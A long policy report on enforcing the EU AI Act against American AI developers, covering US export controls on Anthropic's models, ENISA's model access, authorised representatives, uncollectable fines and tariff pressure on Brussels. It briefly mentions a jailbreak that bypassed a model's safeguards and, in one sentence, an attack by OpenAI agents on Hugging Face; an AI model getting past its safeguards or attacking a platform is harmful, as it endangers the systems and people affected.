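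The first formal investigations may both concern American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, over the summer's breaches. The AI Office sent its requests about the breaches after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). No similar breach by a Mistral model is publicly known, so there is no European case to compare them with.

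Two cases against American developers would not be unusual either. If the AI Office picked developers at random from the twelve on Epoch's 2025 list, the first two would both be American about 32% of the time, and the first five would all be American less than 3% of the time. The AI Office does not choose at random, and it has good reason to start with the models that pose the greatest risks. But a long series of exclusively American cases would require an explanation based on risk or conduct.

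Comparisons between companies with the same fault would be more convincing than such totals. For example, an American developer and Mistral might both fail to identify their web crawlers. If the AI Office gave Mistral a year to fix the problem but fined the American company after a month, and nothing in their conduct explained the difference, that would be strong evidence of discriminatory enforcement. The same comparison with Alibaba or DeepSeek would show whether the AI Office was favouring Chinese companies, although it may simply find companies without European offices harder to pursue.

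The public record will probably remain incomplete, because the EU's procedural rules allow the Commission to investigate a provider and request measures before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It could therefore settle one company's problems privately and make another's public. To rule this out, an outside reviewer such as the European Court of Auditors would need to see the confidential files, including those on companies that never received a formal request.

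## Washington's own controls on advanced models

The Trump administration spent 2025 arguing that governments should leave AI developers alone. In 2026 it began arranging to test advanced models before release, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two such models. Its conduct at home therefore helps show whether it objects to government oversight of advanced models or only to European oversight.

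### The change of course in May

The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model capable of hacking, which the company gave only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By early May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover pre-release evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations (Jordamøn, *LLMs on Lockdown*, 2026).

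Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the system the White House was considering to drug approval, with models reaching the public only after safety testing. That would have been stricter than the AI Act, which requires no approval before release.

Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft, PBS reports, and told reporters he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June, without a ceremony.

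The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they choose together with the government. The order bars the use of these provisions to require a licence or clearance for new models.

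A White House official told Axios that the voluntary AI framework was complete by the August deadline but would not describe its contents (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). American allies were among those waiting to see it. Forlini (2026) reported that companies reviewed it in Washington on 4 August and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

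The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts the classified American test with the AI Act's public criteria. The EU publishes its computing threshold, but developers learn the American one only if the government shares it. The American system is also voluntary and much narrower than the European one. It concentrates on cyberattacks and sets no duties on copyright or public documentation.

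### The June restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter gave no specific reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

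The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It disagreed that this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

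On 26 June, in response to a government request rather than an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default". TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the administration was to approve customers case by case, and that the Office of Science and Technology Policy was one of the two offices whose concerns prompted the request. The office's director, Kratsios, launched the Carolina Principles in September.

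| Measure | What it required | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Agencies had to design a voluntary framework for government access before release | The president's executive authority | Framework complete by August, but unpublished |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | A licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Relaxed for some Mythos 5 users on 26 June, withdrawn on 30 June |
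| Request to OpenAI, June | A first release limited to selected partners | None cited; OpenAI agreed | General release in July |

The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Lutnick attributed their withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. Lutnick did not concede that he had lacked the authority to impose the controls, so the department could try to use that authority again.

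That authority is open to challenge. The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have this power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

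The department had taken the opposite position a year earlier. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's export controls on AI because they would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The analysis also mentions speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026. If so, the June letter may reflect the administration's relations with one company more than its general view of oversight, though that would not fully explain the request to OpenAI two weeks later.

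By July, Washington had gone further against an American developer than Brussels ever had. It had in effect recalled two commercial models within hours and without a public explanation. This makes it hard to argue that the administration opposes all government control of advanced models.

### The Commission's reply

On 14 June the Commission replied that the export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The administration has made the same complaint about European digital rules. The description fits Lutnick's letter better than the AI Act, because the letter explicitly distinguished between Americans and foreigners. Washington could answer that governments routinely treat foreigners differently in export controls, and that trade agreements leave them wide freedom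 on national security.

The next day Virkkunen called for cooperation on advanced AI and said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, MLex reported. She later told Bloomberg she had raised the ban with the Trump administration herself, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*.

### Access to models as leverage

The episode revealed a different kind of leverage from tariffs, which make European exports more expensive in America. An export control can cut Europe off from a product it cannot yet make itself, and can keep that product from the regulator that wants to test it.

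The June letter covered every foreign person, which would include the AI Office's staff and any European experts it appointed to evaluate a model. If a developer received a demand for access under Article 92 while a similar order was in force, it would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would almost certainly obey its own government and argue in Europe that it had no lawful alternative. The AI Office could still ask for documents, but some of them might also need a licence, because US export law can cover technical information.

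Using this leverage also hurts the United States. The June letter deprived American customers of the models as well, and Anthropic would have lost its foreign sales under a longer ban. With more time, a developer could probably build a system to exclude only foreign users, which would let Americans keep access, but the developer would still lose the foreign revenue. The AI Office also has less reason to evaluate a model that nobody in Europe can use, although someone elsewhere could still use it to attack European computers.

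US officials are not publicly known to have threatened to withhold a model because of the AI Act. The June letter concerned a jailbreak, and it affected countries that had no dispute with Washington over AI rules. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

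### Which European bodies got access

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than the AI Office, sought access to Mythos. By May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access, a spokesperson told The Parliament Magazine (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). OpenAI was already discussing access to a comparable model, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

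Accounts differ on whether ENISA was using Mythos when the ban came. The Next Web lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access. But the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* fits better with the Commission's version, since it describes continuing talks on how to make the access secure. The ban therefore probably interrupted negotiations over access that ENISA did not yet have.

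On 10 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Newman (2026) that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). ENISA also had access to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. It did not have access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

The American controls had ended ten weeks before that confirmation, so they directly explain only a small part of the delay. The Next Web reports in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. This suggests that the developer's willingness matters as much as Washington's permission or more, at least while no export control is in force.

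Neither Washington nor any developer is publicly known to have refused the AI Office an evaluation under Article 92. ENISA's access depended on the companies' consent, and the agency cannot fine them or order changes to their models. Before enforcement began, AI Office director Lucilla Sioli said the EU's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI offered "a blueprint to organize access" to models, IAPP reports. It remains unclear how Washington would respond to a compulsory evaluation.

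### Similar checks or sole control

Jordamøn argues that the two governments started from opposite positions and converged on scrutiny of the most powerful models. On this reading, they now disagree mainly about jurisdiction. IAPP also sees similarities between the EU's action plan and Trump's order. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the June controls by citing security concerns that affect "both the United States and our allies".

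If the two sides want similar checks, they could recognise each other's evaluations, though neither is known to have formally proposed this. The closest American precedent is from March 2025, when the trade associations wrote to Trump asking for voluntary domestic evaluations that foreign regulators would accept. On the European side, von der Leyen's plan to cooperate with like-minded countries on evaluation could provide an opening.

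A limited version would not need a treaty. If a developer gave the AI Office a thorough CAISI report, the office might be able to judge compliance without repeating the tests. Both sides would save scarce experts' time, and fewer people would handle the model.

Recognition would work best for cyberattacks, which both governments want to test for. It would leave out much of what the AI Act covers, such as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the AI Office cannot judge a classified test it has not seen. It also could not easily base a fine on one, since the provider has a right to see and answer the case against it. For recognition to work in the other direction, Washington would have to trust European testers with models it considers sensitive enough to restrict.

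Alternatively, Washington may want sole control. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, the framework is unpublished, and the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June were American. Google's 2025 proposal to leave in-depth evaluation to home governments would have had a similar effect.

The administration gave Europeans another reason for suspicion by planning to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. The pact was to be endorsed in San Francisco on 15 November. EU countries objected that its definitions were vague and that it could threaten their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

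Yet Washington lifted the controls after 18 days, and ENISA received Mythos 5 without any known US objection, so it seems unlikely that the government was determined to keep Europeans away from advanced models. The evidence best supports a position between the two readings, in which Washington accepts government testing and tolerates European testing that developers agree to, but wants to be able to decide who gets a model when it sees a threat to national security. That position leaves room for shared evaluations on cyberattacks, but is much harder to reconcile with Europe having the power to order changes to an American model or remove it from the market.

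### The midterms and the EU's push for a global agreement

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact, hoping that a weakened Trump and a backlash against technology companies would make agreement more likely. Brussels had so far failed to persuade Trump and was warning that fierce competition was leading developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing.

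Virkkunen argued for a global pact on the grounds that incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are often international and likely to happen again. A shared system would help most in such cases, since the developer, the victims and the investigators may all be in different countries.

The new Congress can hold hearings, pass laws and control spending, but the president still conducts foreign policy and can veto its bills. A Congress more worried about AI would not necessarily give Europe better access to American models. It could require testing by law, which would make American rules easier for the EU to recognise. But it could also pass the bill on remote access and give the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis for withholding a model from foreigners.

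## Authorised representatives and the reach of EU law into the United States

The US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours because the company, its staff and most of its assets are within reach of American courts. The Commission lacks comparable power over American developers because EU officials cannot search their offices, seize their money or question their engineers in the United States without American cooperation.

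The AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU that deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. Friedl (2025) lists similar requirements in several other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices. These requirements give people and authorities in Europe a contact they can easily reach.

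### What Article 54 requires

Under Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the arrangement works as follows:

1. Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative established inside it.
2. The provider makes the appointment by written mandate, which the representative must have accepted as well as received, according to the definition in SpringLex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office can ask for a copy in an official EU language.
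3. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, including the safety duties if the model carries systemic risk.
4. It keeps a copy of the documentation available to the AI Office and national authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market.
5. If the AI Office makes a reasoned request, the representative must supply the information needed to show compliance. It must also cooperate with any action the office takes over the model.
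6. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking its duties, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why.

The mandate must also allow the AI Office to address the representative "in addition to or instead of" the provider. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the mandate must cover every task the Act gives representatives, so a company cannot appoint one that merely forwards letters.

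The authorised representative's copy of the documentation could help if Washington restricted exports of AI technology again. The AI Office could ask for papers already in Dublin or Berlin, although a cautious representative might still want legal advice before handing them over. But the documentation only describes the model, so the AI Office would still need access from the developer to test the model in depth.

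The duty to resign makes the representative a possible but probably poor source of warnings. A subsidiary would have to report its own parent company. An outside firm would have to give up a paying client, and it knows mainly what that client chooses to send it. Resignation also leaves the AI Office without a European contact just when it has learned of a problem, and Article 54 sets no deadline for appointing a replacement.

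### Which developers need a representative

The duty to appoint an authorised representative depends on whether a model is on the EU market. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets this broadly. A provider can place a model on the market by offering it through a programming interface, a cloud service, a download, a chatbot website or a mobile app. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

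The guidelines also cover models that reach Europe inside another company's product. Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission would treat the developer as the model's provider unless the developer had excluded the EU market in a "clear and unequivocal way". In that case, the Canadian company would become the provider and need its own representative. This is the Commission's reading of the Act, and the Court of Justice could take a different view.

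A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. An American company that retrained one of Mistral's models on that scale and sold the result in Europe would therefore need a representative, although Mistral does not.

Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. The guidelines define "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or redistribution, or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. A model also does not qualify if its developer offers it only on a platform that charges for access or shows advertisements.

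Because of the exemption, if an open-source developer in Texas or Hangzhou does not publish its training summary, the AI Office has no representative in Europe to ask about it.

### Who represents the American developers

Article 54 does not create a public register of representatives. Anyone who wants to know who represents a developer has to look in the company's own publications, such as its training summaries or terms of service.

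Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all have subsidiaries in Ireland, which are obvious candidates for authorised representative. The parent must appoint the subsidiary by written mandate. A group could also try to make its Irish company the provider by having that company place the model on the market. An Irish provider would not need a representative, but it would bear the provider's duties and be liable for the fines.

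Developers without a European subsidiary can hire an outside firm, such as Mätzler's, to represent them. Whether the representative is a subsidiary or a hired firm matters little for routine correspondence, but it could matter a lot if the Commission tried to collect a fine. A large subsidiary has European bank accounts, customers and staff, while a hired representative holds none of the developer's money.

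Representatives of companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, may have more work. The guidelines say these providers may receive more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

### Whether the representative is liable for fines

The AI Act does not make the representative liable for the provider's fines. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models and does not mention their representatives. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) likewise provide for proceedings only against providers.

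Other provisions suggest that legislators deliberately left representatives' liability out of Article 54. Article 99 of the AI Act lets authorities fine the representatives of companies that make high-risk AI systems if those representatives neglect their own duties. Under the Digital Services Act, a legal representative can be held liable for a platform's breaches, and under the EU's medical device rules, a representative can share the manufacturer's liability for a defective device. A court would therefore hesitate to read the same liability into Article 54.

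The GDPR is less clear. Its preamble states that a representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company it represents breaks the rules. The High Court in London considered this wording in *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK Ltd* (2021). The claimant objected to a profile of him in a database run by World Compliance, an American company, and sued its representative, LexisNexis, instead of World Compliance.

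The court dismissed the claim. It held that a representative has its own duties, such as keeping records and cooperating with regulators, but is not liable for the foreign company's breaches. The court reasoned that if legislators had wanted such far-reaching liability, they would have stated it clearly in the law's articles rather than leaving it to the preamble.

The ruling concerned a different law and does not bind EU courts, but its reasoning applies more strongly to Article 54, which has no equivalent of the GDPR's reference to enforcement proceedings. A representative could still be liable under a contract or national law for its own misconduct, such as forging a document.

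Making representatives liable would give the Commission someone in Europe to collect fines from, but it would also make representatives hard to find. Few firms would take the job for a modest annual fee if they might have to pay 3% of a client's worldwide turnover. Small developers with no European subsidiary would have the most trouble, while Google or Microsoft could appoint their own subsidiaries.

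### Why American courts do not collect European fines

American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished judgments that punish an offence against the public from those that compensate a private person. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that compensate. An AI Act fine is a punishment, since a public authority imposes it for breaking a regulatory law and no victim receives the money.

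Many US states have written the same distinction into statute. The model law they follow provides for recognising foreign money judgments, except those for taxes, fines and other penalties. Courts in other countries apply similar rules, and the American one is not aimed at Europe. It spares judges from deciding which foreign governments' policies deserve their help.

A dispute involving Yahoo shows how this works for internet companies. In 2000, a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from online auctions of Nazi memorabilia, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. Yahoo asked American judges to declare the order unenforceable. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, and the judges in the leading opinion considered it very unlikely that any American court would enforce the penalty. By then Yahoo had largely stopped allowing such items on its auction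 site, though it said it had done so for reasons other than the French order.

The Commission's position is much stronger inside the EU. The EU treaties make its fines enforceable in every member state under national civil procedure, so it could collect from a developer's Irish bank account without going to an American court.

### The fines on Clearview AI

The clearest test of European fines on an American company without European assets comes from data protection law. Clearview AI, a New York company, collects pictures of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database mainly to police forces and other government bodies. Five European authorities have fined it:

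| Country | Fine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid by October 2025, according to noyb |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | The authority could not deliver its decision to the company |
| France | €20 million (2022), then €5.2 million (2023) | None of it paid by May 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Clearview did not object; unpaid by October 2025, according to noyb |
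| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Still before the courts in October 2026 |

The four EU countries' fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million. The French authority imposed its second penalty after the company sent no proof within two months that it had obeyed an order to delete data, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Facial recognition*. A spokesperson for the French authority told TechCrunch in May 2023 that Clearview had paid none of the French penalties.

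The Austrian privacy group noyb found in October 2025 that EU authorities had still not worked out how to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview AI. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) also reports noyb's statement that Clearview had not paid the fines.

When France fined Clearview in 2022, the company's chief executive said it had no clients or premises there and was not subject to EU privacy law (Fortune, 2024). Clearview also never appointed the European representative that the GDPR requires, which made it harder for regulators to deliver documents, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on facial recognition. A duty to appoint a representative therefore does little against a company that ignores the law altogether.

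The UK is the only place where Clearview has fought its fine in court. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator had no jurisdiction over the company, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. One question in the appeal is whether British law covers a foreign company's data processing when its clients are foreign police and security services.

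Clearview may have more than money at stake in that case. It argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). But it ignored a similar order in France, so that threat cannot fully explain why it chose to fight in Britain.

Some authorities and campaigners have looked for other ways to pressure Clearview. The Dutch regulator declared that using Clearview's services was illegal, which affects potential customers in the Netherlands whether or not the company pays its fine. It also considered penalising the directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where certain data protection offences can lead to prison, and pointed out that Clearview's managers would be at particular risk if they travelled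 to Europe. Article 101 of the AI Act provides only for fines on providers, so it gives the Commission no such power over executives.

Fines can go uncollected even when a company is within a regulator's reach. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). But an Irish court must confirm these fines before they become payable, and companies such as Google have large businesses in Ireland. Regulators there face long delays, while the EU authorities pursuing Clearview have found no assets to seize.

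Most leading American AI developers resemble Google more than Clearview, because they have European subsidiaries and many paying customers. Clearview's example is more relevant to small developers and to those that offer a model online without setting up a business in Europe.

### If a developer ignores the AI Office

Suppose a developer in Texas sells online access to a model. The developer's worldwide turnover is €200 million a year, including €30 million from European customers. One of those customers is a German software company that builds its product on the model. The developer has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. The AI Office sends it a request for information about its training data and safety tests, and the developer does not reply.

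The AI Office could turn first to the developer's authorised representative. If the representative held the documentation, the office would get much of what it had asked for. If the developer had never supplied the documentation, the representative would have to resign and report the breach. If the developer had never appointed a representative, it would have broken Article 54 as well as ignoring the request.

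The AI Office could also look for evidence elsewhere. The German company could complain to the European Commission about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, including a failure to appoint a representative. The office could probably test the version of the model that ordinary customers can buy. It would need the developer's help to inspect the model's weights or the computers that run it, although the procedural rules allow the Commission to demand access to both.

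If the developer did not respond, the Commission could still fine it. After sending its preliminary findings, the Commission must allow at least 21 days for a response, but it can then decide without one. The maximum fine would be €15 million, because three per cent of the developer's turnover is lower, at €6 million. The developer might cite Washington's warnings to American companies about obeying foreign rules, but the AI Act contains no exception for such warnings.

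Waiting would not help the developer much either. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and each attempt to collect restarts that period.

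Collecting the fine would be difficult because an American court would almost certainly refuse to help. But a company with European customers usually has some assets in Europe. The German software company owes the developer money for using the model, and a German court might be able to redirect those payments to the Commission. The developer could make this harder by selling through an American reseller or demanding payment in advance. An unpaid fine could also discourage it from opening a European office or moving money through a European bank.

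The Commission could then target the developer's sales by requesting that it restrict or withdraw the model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. An unanswered letter alone would not meet this test, but it might if the model had also helped someone attack a hospital's computers.

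The developer could ignore that order too, because its servers are in Texas, but its European customers could not safely do so. The German company would have to consider whether it could lawfully keep selling a product built on the model, and whether its own customers would still want it. App stores and cloud companies with European operations would have similar doubts. EU product law also lets authorities require that access to an online service be restricted when nothing else can remove a serious risk, though it is uncertain how they would apply this to a model used through many different products.

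Market access is the Commission's main leverage over such a developer because sales are all it has in Europe. An unpaid fine costs it little, but leaving the market would cost it €30 million in sales every year. Market access also matters more than the fine for large developers, even though the Commission could collect from them. A company with worldwide sales of €100 billion, a fifth of them in Europe, would risk losing €20 billion in sales a year, more than six times the maximum fine.

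The EU has less leverage over a developer that sells little in Europe. If the Texan company earned only €1 million there, it might well leave rather than pay for documentation and testing. Its departure would take an unsupervised model off the EU market, but the German company would have to rebuild its product on another model.

The reach of EU law is weakest for models that anyone can download. A developer can stop offering the weights, but it cannot delete the copies already on European computers, and it may have no European sales to lose.

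## How tariffs, trade investigations and visa bans are used to press Brussels

Market access is the main leverage that the Commission has over American developers and that Washington has over the Commission. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, mostly medicines, cars, machinery and other products unrelated to AI models. Exporters hurt by a tariff could press their governments and the Commission to give way.

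Since February 2025 the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over EU digital taxes, platform laws and antitrust fines. It has also used measures unrelated to trade, such as visa bans. As far as is known, it has not named the AI Act in any of these steps, so the pressure on AI enforcement has been indirect. The Commission has reason to expect that fining OpenAI would provoke much the same reaction as fining Google.

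### How a Section 301 investigation works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices and respond with trade restrictions. An investigation has four stages:

1. USTR opens the investigation, on its own initiative or after a petition, and publishes a notice defining the practice at issue. It must also ask the foreign government for consultations.
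2. It collects written comments and holds a public hearing.
3. It decides, usually within 12 months, whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens or restricts US commerce.
4. If so, it chooses a remedy. It can impose duties on goods, charge fees on foreign services or restrict them, or negotiate a settlement.

USTR (2026) opened investigations into manufacturing overcapacity on 11 March 2026. The office requested consultations with 16 economies, including the EU. It took comments until 15 April and scheduled hearings for 5 to 8 May, according to EY (2026). It announced its findings and proposed tariffs in November.

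USTR makes the finding, and companies can challenge it only in American courts. The remedy can target an industry outside the dispute. TrendForce (2026) points out that Washington could respond to a dispute over digital platforms with tariffs on physical goods. A dispute over a chatbot's safety tests could therefore lead to a tariff on German cars.

### The Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026

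For most of 2025, Trump could threaten the EU with tariffs without using Section 301. He imposed his broadest tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that requires no investigation, hearing or comment period. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law did not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced them with a 10% import tax under a provision that allows such taxes for only 150 days, and the tax expired on 24 July.

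Section 301 became the main replacement for the old tariffs. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected tariffs to return to "their old rate" once the temporary tax ended. The firm describes the Section 301 investigations as an effort to recreate the old tariffs exactly. Greer promised an accelerated timetable. The forced labour investigations, which Thompson Hine (2026) described in March, led to tariffs on about 60 trading partners in July, just over four months later.

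The ruling made sudden threats less credible, because the president can no longer impose a tariff under emergency powers a few days after a fine he dislikes. But a tariff that follows a Section 301 investigation is harder to remove. The law sets no maximum rate, and the tariff can last four years, or longer if American companies ask for an extension. In 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the Section 301 tariffs Trump imposed on China in his first term. Two small businesses have nevertheless sued over the forced-labour tariffs, arguing that the government misused Section 301 to restore the tariffs it had lost, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*.

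The threat of tariffs works best if the EU can avoid them by giving way. If Washington wants to use the new tariffs to restore its old ones whatever the EU does, concessions on digital rules may gain Europe little.

### The dispute in order

The table lists the main steps and what each concerned.

| Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Presidential memorandum | Digital taxes and foreign fines; its fact sheet also names the Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act |
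| August 2025 | EU-US joint statement | "Unjustified digital trade barriers" |
| September 2025 | Threat of a Section 301 investigation | Fines on Google and Apple |
| December 2025 | Threat against European service companies | "Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff | New digital services taxes |
| June 2026 | European Parliament approves the trade deal | Mainly tariffs on goods |
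| July 2026 | Letter from 25 members of Congress | Mainly the Digital Markets Act |
| July 2026 | Trump announces a Section 301 investigation | Fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon |
| November 2026 | Proposed 15% tariff on EU goods | Manufacturing overcapacity |

### The memorandum and the trade deal

The memorandum Trump signed on 21 February 2025 was largely about digital services taxes, which countries such as France charge on the revenue that large technology companies earn there. He told the Trade Representative to consider reviving the investigations into these taxes from his first term. The law firm Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) notes that, according to the accompanying fact sheet, the two platform laws would also face scrutiny.

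The French case from that first term is the closest precedent for a tariff over European digital policy. USTR opened an investigation in July 2019 and found the tax discriminatory that December. It announced a 25% duty on $1.3 billion of French goods in July 2020, then suspended the duty before it took effect. The threat helped bring about negotiations on an international tax agreement, but France kept its tax.

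The EU and the United States reached their trade deal in July 2025 and set out its terms in a joint statement on 21 August. Washington capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, and the EU agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial products. Both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The statement's main commitment on AI was an EU plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

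The phrase about digital barriers allowed each side to claim that it had conceded nothing. The Commission maintained that it had kept its digital laws out of the deal. Greer later cited the deal's language on discrimination against American digital companies, but the published paragraph on digital trade does not use the word "discrimination". He could argue that any discriminatory rule is an unjustified barrier, and the Commission could reply that its rules are justified. The statement is not a binding treaty and provides for no tribunal, so no one has the authority to settle the question.

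Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened to impose additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes or regulations and to restrict exports of American technology and chips to them. Chip restrictions would matter more to European AI developers than tariffs on goods, because the developers have few other chip suppliers.

### The Google fine of September 2025

The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology. It had reportedly planned to announce the decision on 1 September, but delayed it after Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, raised concerns. At the time, the EU was waiting for Washington to lower its tariffs on European cars, as the deal required.

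The episode is the best-documented case of trade policy interfering with a decision against an American technology company. But the delay lasted only a few days, and the fine was still one of the largest the Commission had ever imposed. The case fell under the EU's general competition rules, which the Commission has decades of experience enforcing.

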